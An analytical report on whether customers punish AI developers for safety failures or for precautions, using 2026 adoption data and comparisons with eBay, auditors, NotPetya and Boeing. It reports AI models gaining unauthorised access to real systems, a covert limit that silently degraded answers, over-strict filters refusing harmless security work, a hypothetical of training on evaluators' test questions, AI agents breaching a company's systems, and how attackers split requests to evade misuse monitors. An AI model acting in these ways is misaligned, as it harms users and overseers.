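The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for keeping two safety limits. Ordinary customers have also had chances to punish AI developers, sometimes for safety failures and sometimes for precautions that got in the way of work. Safety failures should reduce sales if a reputation for safety earns money, but precautions should reduce sales more than failures do if buyers mainly want a model that does what they ask.

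The most useful public figures are Ramp's adoption rates. The table gives Anthropic's rate around four events. The March and September figures come from adding or subtracting Ramp's published monthly changes.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its responsible scaling policy | Late February | 19.5% (January) | 30.6% (March) |
| Anthropic requires data retention for Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 41% (May) | Almost 44% (July) |
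| Anthropic discloses that its models got into real computer systems | July 30 | Almost 44% (July) | 43.7% (September) |
| News breaks of an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems | October 28 | 44.8% (October) | – |

Anthropic did not lose a noticeable share of its customers after any of the first three events. But these rates would not show one of the most likely reactions, because a bank that refuses to use Anthropic's newest model and keeps paying for an older one still counts as a customer.

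### Grok's scandals and SpaceX's growth

Few leading AI models have failed as publicly as Grok. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, later apologised. Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

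The Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the antisemitic posts. In January 2026, while the image scandal was still in the news, Defense Secretary Hegseth said Grok would be available on the military's networks.

Businesses have since followed. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid xAI's successor, SpaceX's AI unit, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian calls the unit the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He credits a strong coding product, a popular agent and plentiful computing power, and he thinks much the same things made Anthropic grow.

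This growth is evidence that a bad safety record doesn't shut a developer out of the business market, but Grok might have had far more customers without the scandals. The growth came about nine months after the second scandal, and Grok still had only a seventh as many paying businesses on Ramp as Anthropic. Some of October's new customers may not be new, because SpaceX has renamed the coding tool Cursor as Grok Build, and Ramp may now count Cursor's old customers as SpaceX's.

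The failures also had little to do with what these businesses were buying. An engineer who uses Grok to fix code is much less likely to publish an offensive image than a retailer that uses it for a customer chatbot. A better test would compare Grok's sales for public-facing uses with its sales for coding.

### DeepSeek, where distrust closed a market

Distrust kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of part of the market. On January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop handling Italians' data. Within weeks, Australia, Taiwan and several American states had banned its app from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator had suspended new downloads, which did not resume until April. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let employees use the app.

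The bans came so soon after R1's release that there is no earlier period of normal business sales to compare with. They do show that distrust can close a market, but most of these governments were worried about where DeepSeek kept people's data and whether the Chinese state could demand it. The governments did not rank developers on how well they tested their models, and better testing would not have got DeepSeek readmitted.

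DeepSeek also lost more revenue than influence. It had published R1's parameters, so Microsoft could offer the model on its own cloud service while keeping DeepSeek's app off its employees' computers. Customers who used R1 through Microsoft sent no data to China and paid DeepSeek nothing. Distrust of the company didn't stop businesses from using its model, which helps explain how Chinese models could later account for most of American companies' spending on open models.

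### Anthropic's own lapses

In late February 2026, Anthropic, which has made many safety promises, replaced a binding commitment in its responsible scaling policy with a non-binding framework. Customers appear not to have minded, as Anthropic's adoption rate on Ramp rose faster in March than in February.

Investors didn't seem to mind either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had the binding commitment when it was worth $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion. By the time the company filed to go public, its valuation had reached $965 billion. The post does not claim that the valuation caused the change.

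The timing makes this a poor test of whether customers care about broken promises. The change came in the same week as the final confrontation with the Pentagon, so people reading about Anthropic then probably read mostly about its refusal to give up its limits. Only customers who followed the subject closely would have learned that Anthropic had loosened another commitment.

A second alleged lapse involved customers directly. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a powerful model, from the public but let some outside companies use it. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic broke its own policy by giving them access without publishing an analysis of how the model changed Anthropic's assessment of risk. Some of these companies praised the model in Anthropic's announcement. If the allegation is right, they either didn't notice the missing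 analysis or cared more about early access.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published about a month later, mentions plans for an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's adoption rate was flat over the next two months, while OpenAI's rose from about 40% to 40.6%. A difference that small could easily be noise, or it could reflect OpenAI's newer products. Some buyers may also have been reassured that Anthropic reported the incidents itself, and penalizing it for doing so would discourage developers from disclosing incidents.

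The latest case is a security failure. Abdullahi (2026) reported on October 28, in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, that agents run by the start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic said that they had not reached its source code, its models' parameters or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

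Former members of DOGE, the government cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led, founded Cathedral. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) emphasizes that connection, which may lead some customers to discount the story because Musk also owns a rival developer. But Anthropic confirmed the intrusion.

The news broke three days before the end of October, so Ramp's figures for that month can't show how customers reacted. Customers may not react much. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connections between corporate systems and outside applications an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva. If he is right, a bank that leaves Anthropic over this will find the same weakness at its next supplier. A cautious bank might instead leave less of its data with any supplier. Many regulated customers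 had been demanding since June that Anthropic keep less of their data.

### Why monitoring for misuse needs stored data

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and began keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days. Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention, under which a developer doesn't keep the text once the model has answered. The new rule overrode those agreements for Fable, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that customers could not opt out. The rule also applied to customers who bought the model through a cloud company.

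The rule had a technical reason. A careful attacker can divide a cyberattack into small tasks and send them in separate sessions from several accounts. The attacker might ask how a login page works in one session and ask for help testing passwords in another. An honest programmer could make either request. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't connect them, so it would have to block many honest users or let the attacker through.

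Stored data allow a developer to look for patterns. Suppose that 1% of ordinary programming requests ask about a particular kind of software flaw. An ordinary account that sent 100 requests would make about one such request, so a single one means almost nothing. The chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million, so ten would justify a closer look, but a system can detect that pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier requests.

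The same records can protect the customer. If criminals steal an employee's password and use the company's Claude account, the records can show a suspicious change in hours, subjects and volume even if each request looks normal. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

### Why regulated customers objected

For a bank, hospital or law firm, a stored copy of a conversation is a liability even if nobody misuses it. Thieves can steal it, and courts may be able to demand it. The bank must also audit any supplier that holds client data, name it to clients and write it into contracts. Some rules restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, drug safety reports or financial information that isn't public yet. An Anthropic employee might not be allowed to read a suspicious conversation that contains such material,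 even for a good reason.

Anthropic knew this. Anthropic tells prospective customers that Claude Enterprise satisfies the policies on data retention, access and audits that "typically block adoption".

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt Fable. Microsoft, which sells Claude through its cloud service, restricted its own employees' use of the model. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) warned companies in medicine, finance and law about the data retention policy, though JetStream sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI.

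Anthropic's caution kept these customers from buying, even though they are supposed to value it most. Anthropic understood safety as preventing misuse, while the customers understood it as privacy, and many of them chose privacy when the two conflicted.

Few customers would have had to leave Anthropic altogether, so the damage would barely show in adoption rates. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that customers with zero retention could keep using older Claude models on the old terms, but had to keep Fable out of any workspace covered by zero retention.

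### How customers changed the precaution

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor its most capable models for misuse without keeping customers' text. Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than a month later and less than three months after introducing the 30-day rule.

Under the new scheme, a customer can keep the stored text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine a rolling window of activity for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop weapons. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

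Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said that customers had helped to shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Another customer quoted by Anthropic said the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose these testimonials, but by publishing them it in effect admitted that it had lost work because of the old rule.

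Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. That zero price is the closest thing to a market price for this kind of safety. Anthropic paid to build the system and did not raise its charges to recover the cost, although some regulated customers badly wanted it. The obvious explanation is competition, because once OpenAI had announced something similar, this kind of privacy was on its way to becoming a minimum requirement.

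Customers objected to losing control of their data, but they didn't make Anthropic give up monitoring. Anthropic says they generally understood why monitoring mattered, and several wanted help watching their own AI agents. The resulting precaution may protect outsiders about as well as before and protects customers better, at least if customers' staff follow up the warnings. If the misuse comes from inside the customer's company, warning that company protects less well than warning Anthropic.

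The change has taken time to reach customers. Some could use Fable with zero retention while they waited, an arrangement that ends on December 31 for Amazon's cloud customers, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

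Anthropic also told investors about Fable's data retention on page 49 of its S-1, according to Mowshowitz. He blames the issue for part of the weak third quarter but doesn't estimate how much.

### Refused requests and hidden limits

Anthropic also limited what Fable 5 would do. When a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's filters could block it and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users were told when this happened. Anthropic said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests.

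Most of the requests that such a filter catches will be harmless, even if it is quite accurate, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious. A filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions will stop about 10,000 honest sessions, so more than 99% of the sessions it stops will be honest.

Switching Fable sessions to an older model hurts some customers more than others. If the older model is worth 20% less and takes over in 5% of sessions, the average customer loses 1% of Fable's value, while a security company with 60% of its sessions rerouted loses 12%. *AI Waves 13* reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused anything loosely connected to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, complained that asking for secure code could trigger the switch to the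 weaker model. Such rules can discourage people who defend computer systems, because their work closely resembles an attacker's.

Anthropic admitted that the filters were too strict and promised fewer mistakes. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because customers can easily notice a refusal and try the same request on a rival's model. Economists would call wrongful refusals an experience quality, meaning one that customers can judge by using the product.

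Anthropic had also secretly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, so a researcher might receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Researchers and software developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". On June 10, a day after the model's release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had backed down.

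The open research platform alphaXiv pointed out that a researcher whose experiment fails needs to know whether the idea was wrong, the code was wrong or the AI provider had interfered. Anthropic defended the invisible limit in a statement quoted by Willison, saying that visible limits take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that an invisible limit can be narrower and catch fewer honest users. But it called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

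Anthropic had used a hidden change in quality as a safety measure, which is what customers of a credence good fear. The change may have prevented some misuse, but it also gave customers a reason to wonder what else they couldn't see. No public count exists of how many left, and one day was hardly long enough for a company to cancel a contract.

Anthropic can also lose sales by refusing customers. Businesses that it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least eight times the Pentagon agreement's maximum value. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. But it would not lose all of this revenue, and some of these customers may have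 broken commercial terms without endangering anyone.

### What a delayed release could cost

In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 50 partners, a number that grew to 150 in June. The partners paid for access, so Anthropic still earned some money from the model. Two months after the announcement, it released Fable, a version with more safeguards.

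Delays are expensive because AI models earn most of their money while they are new. Those less than six months old bring in over 80% of a quarter's revenue. Suppose a developer delays a model by *t* months. Its monthly revenue is *R*, and new models bring in a share *s* of that. The delayed model would have earned a share *n* of the new models' revenue, and customers who can't have it would spend a fraction *k* of that money on the developer's older models instead. The lost revenue is

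L = t × R × s × n × (1 − k)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If the 80% figure applies to Anthropic and the delayed model would have earned half of the revenue from new models, it would have brought in $2.26 billion a month. If customers instead spent three-quarters of that on older Claude models, a one-month delay would cost Anthropic about $570 million in revenue.

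The estimated loss depends heavily on *k*, the share of the money that customers would have spent on older models anyway. The loss is $113 million if that share is 95%, and $1.13 billion if half of the money would have gone to rivals. Customers who already pay two suppliers can move their work easily, which should lower *k* and increase the revenue lost to caution.

The calculation also assumes that the model would have sold as well in its first month as in later ones, and that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. Either assumption could be wrong, in which case the example overstates the loss. It further assumes that the delay would not hold up later models. If it did, Anthropic would lose a month's advantage with each release.

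A delay can pay for itself if it prevents a failure that customers would punish. If a serious failure would cost Anthropic $10 billion in profit, and the $570 million would all have been profit, the month's delay would have to reduce the chance of that failure by 5.7 percentage points to break even. The mild reactions to the lapses described above suggest that most failures cost far less than $10 billion, which makes a delay harder to justify on commercial grounds alone.

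The delay may even have helped to sell the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as scare-mongering for marketing purposes. Calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable, so any customers this attracted may have been buying capability rather than safety.

### Too many things changed at once

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The retention rule may not explain the slowdown, because Anthropic had also cut its prices and OpenAI was selling stronger products.

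Fable was available to customers for only three days in June before Anthropic switched it off in response to the government's export controls. It returned on July 1 and stayed on sale for the whole third quarter, when growth slowed, but that timing does not show that Fable's return drove customers away.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the remedy, its new safeguards, together with a better model, Fable 5.1, and a 75% cut in what customers pay when Claude refers back to information it has already processed. Here too, if banks bought more Claude that month, any of the three could have been the reason.

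Ramp's adoption rate is also too coarse to show a reaction among regulated customers alone. If they made up 5% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp and a fifth of them left, Anthropic's rate would fall from 44.8% to about 44.4%. The rate changed by more than that in October for other reasons.

Anthropic could use its own records to better estimate how the retention rule affected sales. Eligible customers probably did not all regain zero retention on the same day, because Anthropic and its cloud partners contact them individually and the permanent system is arriving in phases. Customers who regained it early and those who regained it late could buy the same models at the same list prices. If spending rose at the first group of banks as soon as they regained zero retention, and at the second group only when their turn came, the rule had been holding back spending in both groups. The size of the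 increase would show how much revenue the precaution had cost Anthropic.

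## Evidence from other industries on certification and safety failures

Too much changed at once in the AI market during 2026 to isolate the effect of a safety lapse or a certificate on sales. Researchers have had longer to study older markets where buyers also struggle to judge quality, and some of those markets allow better comparisons. On eBay, for example, the same seller may offer the same item with and without a badge for reliability.

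These markets differ from AI in ways that affect how far their lessons carry over.

| Market | How buyers learn of a failure | Suppliers to choose from | How fast a buyer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers on eBay | Within days, when a parcel is late or wrong | Thousands | Immediately |
| Auditors of large companies | Often years later, when a fraud comes out | Four large networks and some smaller firms | Usually between yearly audits |
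| Large passenger jets | At once, from the news | Two | Over several years |
| AI models | Quickly for wrong answers, perhaps never for broken promises about data | Three leading developers and several others | Days to months |

### What a badge is worth to a seller

In 2009 eBay introduced a "top rated" badge for reliable sellers. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) measures the badge's effect on sales on eBay's British site. Sellers gain and lose the badge abruptly, and many list identical items at the same price with and without it. The paper compares listings within 1.6 million such sets from nearly 23,000 sellers, so differences between products or sellers can't explain its estimate of the badge's effect.

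eBay's seller badge raised the chance that a listing would end in a sale by 7%. Buyers would pay about 89 pence more for a typical £14 item if the seller had the badge, a premium of 6% to 7%. The estimate leaves out any sales gained because eBay showed badged listings more prominently. It is therefore better evidence of whether a badge helps a company beat rivals already admitted to a tender than of whether it helps the company get into one.

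The badge was worth about 50% more in product categories where few listings had one than in categories where many did. When more sellers earned badges, other sellers in the category lost sales, especially those that already had a badge. If AI certificates work the same way, an early one, such as Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, loses value as more rivals pass the same audit.

However, the badge may have been valuable because of the information it gave buyers, rather than because it was scarce. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that few sellers earn badges in categories where many are unreliable, so buyers learn more about a seller from a badge there. A certificate that is rare only because it is new would not have that value.

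Two other results are discouraging for Anthropic. The badge helped sellers with short records about 45% more than sellers with long ones, which suggests that an AI certificate would do more for a newcomer. The badge also had almost twice as much effect in categories with many competing sellers as in those dominated by a few, and a few developers dominate AI.

eBay's badge also reflects how a seller has treated earlier buyers, who could see for themselves whether the parcel arrived on time. Certificates for AI developers mostly cover procedures that no customer sees. The eBay premium is therefore weak evidence that businesses would pay extra for certified precautions against, say, engineered epidemics.

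Other kinds of protection can partly substitute for a certificate. Elfenbein and colleagues cite research on eBay's American site, where certification mattered less after eBay introduced a buyer protection programme. But they also cite a study of online tractor sales in which a warranty could not substitute for the seller's reputation. Businesses' AI contracts are closer in price to tractors than to £14 parcels, so a developer's safety record might still matter even if it promises to cover losses.

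Grades can also encourage the wrong kind of caution. Another study they cite found that hospitals in New York may have turned away very sick patients to avoid poor grades on a public report card. An AI developer that wanted a high safety score could similarly refuse honest requests from doctors and security researchers more often.

### Certificates that businesses buy

ISO 9001, a quality management standard, is closer to the certificates that AI developers obtain. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales grew faster.

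The certificate may have reassured customers, but at least three other explanations are possible. The new procedures may have improved the products. Better-managed companies may have been more likely to adopt the standard, and matching can only partly correct for this. Or a company may have sought the certificate because it expected to grow, for example by supplying a large customer that required one.

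The eBay study largely avoids these problems because it compares each seller with itself over a short period. A similar study could not use Anthropic's certificates because the company obtained them while its models and sales force were also changing. A better test would follow a developer that lost a certificate for an administrative reason and regained it a month later, while selling the same model throughout.

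### How customers react when a supplier loses their data

Individual customers seem to forgive data breaches quickly. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines an unexpected breach at a food-delivery platform in India. Digital payments immediately fell by 9% relative to cash payments, but the gap had disappeared three months later. If the gap closed steadily, the total shift was only about 1% of a year's digital payments. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

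Few of the food-delivery customers left. Paying in cash let them keep ordering without trusting the platform with their payment details. Similarly, businesses objected to Claude Fable's data-retention rule but kept using older Claude models.

Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied a retailer that sold through several channels. They compared customers whose information was exposed in a breach with customers whose information was not. The exposed customers spent less, but some moved to channels the breach had not affected. Janakiraman and colleagues conclude that having several channels can reduce the damage. Anthropic might benefit in the same way if a worried customer switched to buying Claude through Amazon.

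This comparison probably understates any loss of reputation. A safety reputation depends at least as much on the trust of customers who were not harmed, and customers whose data were safe could hear the same news. If they also trusted the retailer less, spending would fall in both groups, so the difference between the groups mainly captures the effect of being a victim.

*Are B2B Data Breaches Concerning?* (2024) surveyed 606 business buyers. Those who felt more vulnerable after a major supplier lost their data reported trusting it less, but buyers can still keep paying a supplier they trust less.

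### What businesses did after the NotPetya attack

A cyberattack in 2017 provides better evidence of what businesses do when a supplier fails. On June 27, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. It entered through tax software that companies in Ukraine had to use, then spread worldwide through multinational companies' networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers. Nuance, which sold hospitals a cloud service for transcribing doctors' dictation, lost about $68 million in revenue.

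Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly and found their customers in a database of supply relationships. They compared these customers with similar companies that bought from the same industries but not from the eight. The customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, about four times as much as the eight companies lost.

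Within six months, customers had started 13% to 15% more relationships with new suppliers in the affected industries than the comparison companies had, but they had not yet dropped the suppliers that had failed.

In 2018, the affected customers ended roughly 15% to 20% more supplier relationships in those industries. With the suppliers hit by NotPetya excluded, the difference was about 2% to 7%, which could easily be chance. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that a temporary interruption did lasting damage to the eight companies' reputations for reliability.

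Anthropic's adoption rate on Ramp was flat in the two months after the company disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems. NotPetya's victims might also have seemed to be keeping their customers two months after the attack, because those customers were still arranging replacements. If AI buyers behave similarly, Anthropic's rivals should gain customers first, and any losses at Anthropic could take a year to appear.

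Most of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI, so they already have a replacement. In the NotPetya study, companies with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry accounted for most of the reaction, while companies with five or more suffered no measurable loss of profit. A customer that buys from two AI developers would belong to the first group, but it can probably move a task from Claude to GPT faster than a manufacturer can replace a specialised part. It might therefore skip the slow first stage and change how it divides its work between them.

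The customers in this study reacted when deliveries stopped, which they could not fail to notice. Claude's outages in April 2026 and Fable's withdrawal in June resemble that failure more closely than a skipped safety test does. The study is therefore good evidence that businesses leave unreliable suppliers, but weak evidence that they would leave a supplier whose carelessness had not yet harmed them. It also covers only eight suppliers, and its database consists mostly of large companies.

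### Auditors, whose mistakes are hard to see

Auditing is a better comparison for hidden failures. An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors, who can't check them, have a reason to believe them. Investors may not learn for years that an audit was poor.

ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, belonged to the PwC network. One of its clients, the cosmetics company Kanebo, overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years, and ChuoAoyama auditors admitted their part in the fraud. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audit work for two months. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of the firm's clients then left. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave.

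In the United States, clients might leave a disgraced auditor because lawsuits could bankrupt it and leave investors with nobody to sue. Skinner and Srinivasan chose Japan because investors there rarely sued auditors. They also checked whether clients were only following accountants they knew. No company that left just after the announcement had the same partners sign its accounts before and after the move. Most people still expected ChuoAoyama to survive, so clients were probably not leaving because they thought it would close.

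Of the studies, this one best supports the view that a safety reputation earns money. The customers were businesses that could not easily judge the product, and many of them left a supplier that had lost the public's trust. Like banks and hospitals, they also had to justify their choice of supplier to outsiders.

Yet the suspension itself may have caused some of the departures. Every client had to decide whether to hire a temporary auditor, wait or leave, so many had to start looking for alternatives. Earlier scandals had done less damage to the firm's business. The larger of the two firms that merged to form ChuoAoyama had been the auditor in three earlier accounting frauds, but the merged firm was still one of the biggest in Japan. This evidence suggests that an AI developer would lose many more customers after a bank supervisor's public order against it than after bad publicity.

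Clients also have an unusually strong reason to leave an auditor that has lost its credibility, because they are paying for that credibility. Without it, an audit is worth much less even if the figures are correct. By contrast, a bank that uses Claude to summarise loan applications is paying for the summaries, so it loses little if they are still accurate after a scandal at Anthropic.

About 50 of the clients that left ChuoAoyama stayed within the PwC network by moving to Aarata, a smaller firm that PwC had set up and presented as higher quality. They included Sony and Toyota. A developer that lost the trust of regulated customers might similarly offer them a separate service with stricter controls.

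Clients also seem to dislike auditors that cheat their inspectors. In 2017, it became public that the audit firm KPMG had obtained confidential information about which of its audits the American regulator would inspect. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* (McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues) found that KPMG's clients left at a higher rate afterwards. The AI equivalent would be a developer that secretly obtained an evaluator's test questions and trained its model on the answers. The KPMG result suggests that some business customers would object, even if the model worked as well as before.

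### When customers have nowhere else to go

The safety failures of Boeing's 737 MAX were highly visible. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. No study cited in this report compares affected airlines with a control group, but press reports show that it was hard for customers to leave Boeing.

*Boeing's Stunning Moment of Redemption* (Boucher, 2019) reported that the airline group IAG agreed to take 200 of the aircraft in June 2019, during the grounding. IAG had mostly used Airbus aircraft on short routes, so it may have wanted a second supplier, and it was presumably well placed to ask for a discount. Fortune (2019) reported in December that airlines still had more than 4,000 on order, although Boeing had about 400 finished ones in storage.

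Airbus did gain some business. DW's *What Dubai deals say about the Airbus-Boeing duopoly* reports that Airbus announced orders worth $30 billion in one day at an air show that November. By November 2020, customers had cancelled 448 orders for the MAX, and Boeing had removed another 782 from its backlog because they were too uncertain, according to *Financial impact of the Boeing 737 MAX groundings*. But the pandemic had stopped most air travel by then, which gave airlines another reason to cancel.

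The pattern continued after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing still had orders for more than 5,660 commercial aircraft, and that an airline ordering from Airbus might have to wait until the end of the decade. An airline that distrusted Boeing might have gone years without new planes if it switched.

Anthropic has much less protection than Boeing, because its customers have committed to little future spending and many already use a rival. Boeing's survival is therefore not evidence that an AI developer would survive a comparable disaster. The two markets are more alike when rival developers are short of computing power and, like Airbus, can't take on more customers. Skinner and Srinivasan mention the same limit in auditing, where other firms can't quickly take on many new clients.

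### Whether one company's failure hurts its rivals

A failure can send customers to a company's rivals, but it can also make buyers wary of the whole industry. The Japanese audit scandal appears to have done both. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that it lowered the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients and, to a lesser extent, those of the other large auditors' clients. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* found that the scandal also lowered the share prices of US clients of all four large networks.

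These prices reflect investors' confidence in companies' accounts, not the auditors' sales. The rival auditors probably gained business, since a listed company that leaves one auditor has to hire another. AI buyers can also keep the work with their own employees or postpone a project, so a scandal could shrink the AI market, unlike the audit market.

Airbus was wary of exploiting Boeing's 737 MAX troubles, partly because its own A320neo is a similar aircraft based on a similar strategy, according to Dawn's *Why Airbus isn’t pouncing on Boeing’s 737 MAX turmoil* (2019). The leading AI models are also similar in design. If criminals find a way to make Claude reveal a bank's files, customers of GPT and Gemini will reasonably wonder whether the same trick works on those models. Customers have less reason to doubt other developers when one breaks a promise to delete data.

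A simple calculation shows when rivals gain. Suppose the developer that fails has a share *a* of the market. Frightened buyers cut their spending on every developer by a fraction *x*, and then a fraction *y* of the failed developer's remaining business moves to its rivals in proportion to their size. Each rival's sales are multiplied by

(1 − x) × (1 + y × a ÷ (1 − a))

If a developer with half the market had a safety failure and buyers cut their spending on all AI developers by 10%, its rivals would still gain as long as more than about 11% of its remaining business moved to them. Buyers who already use two suppliers can easily move that much, so a safety failure at Anthropic would probably help OpenAI unless it frightened buyers badly.

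The result is different when a small developer fails. If it had 5% of the market and buyers again cut spending by 10%, its rivals' sales would fall by about 5% even if they won all its remaining customers. Buyers might not react so strongly to a failure at a small company, but if they did, a large developer could not avoid the loss by being careful. It would therefore have a commercial reason to support minimum safety rules for its smaller competitors, even if those rules reduced its premium.
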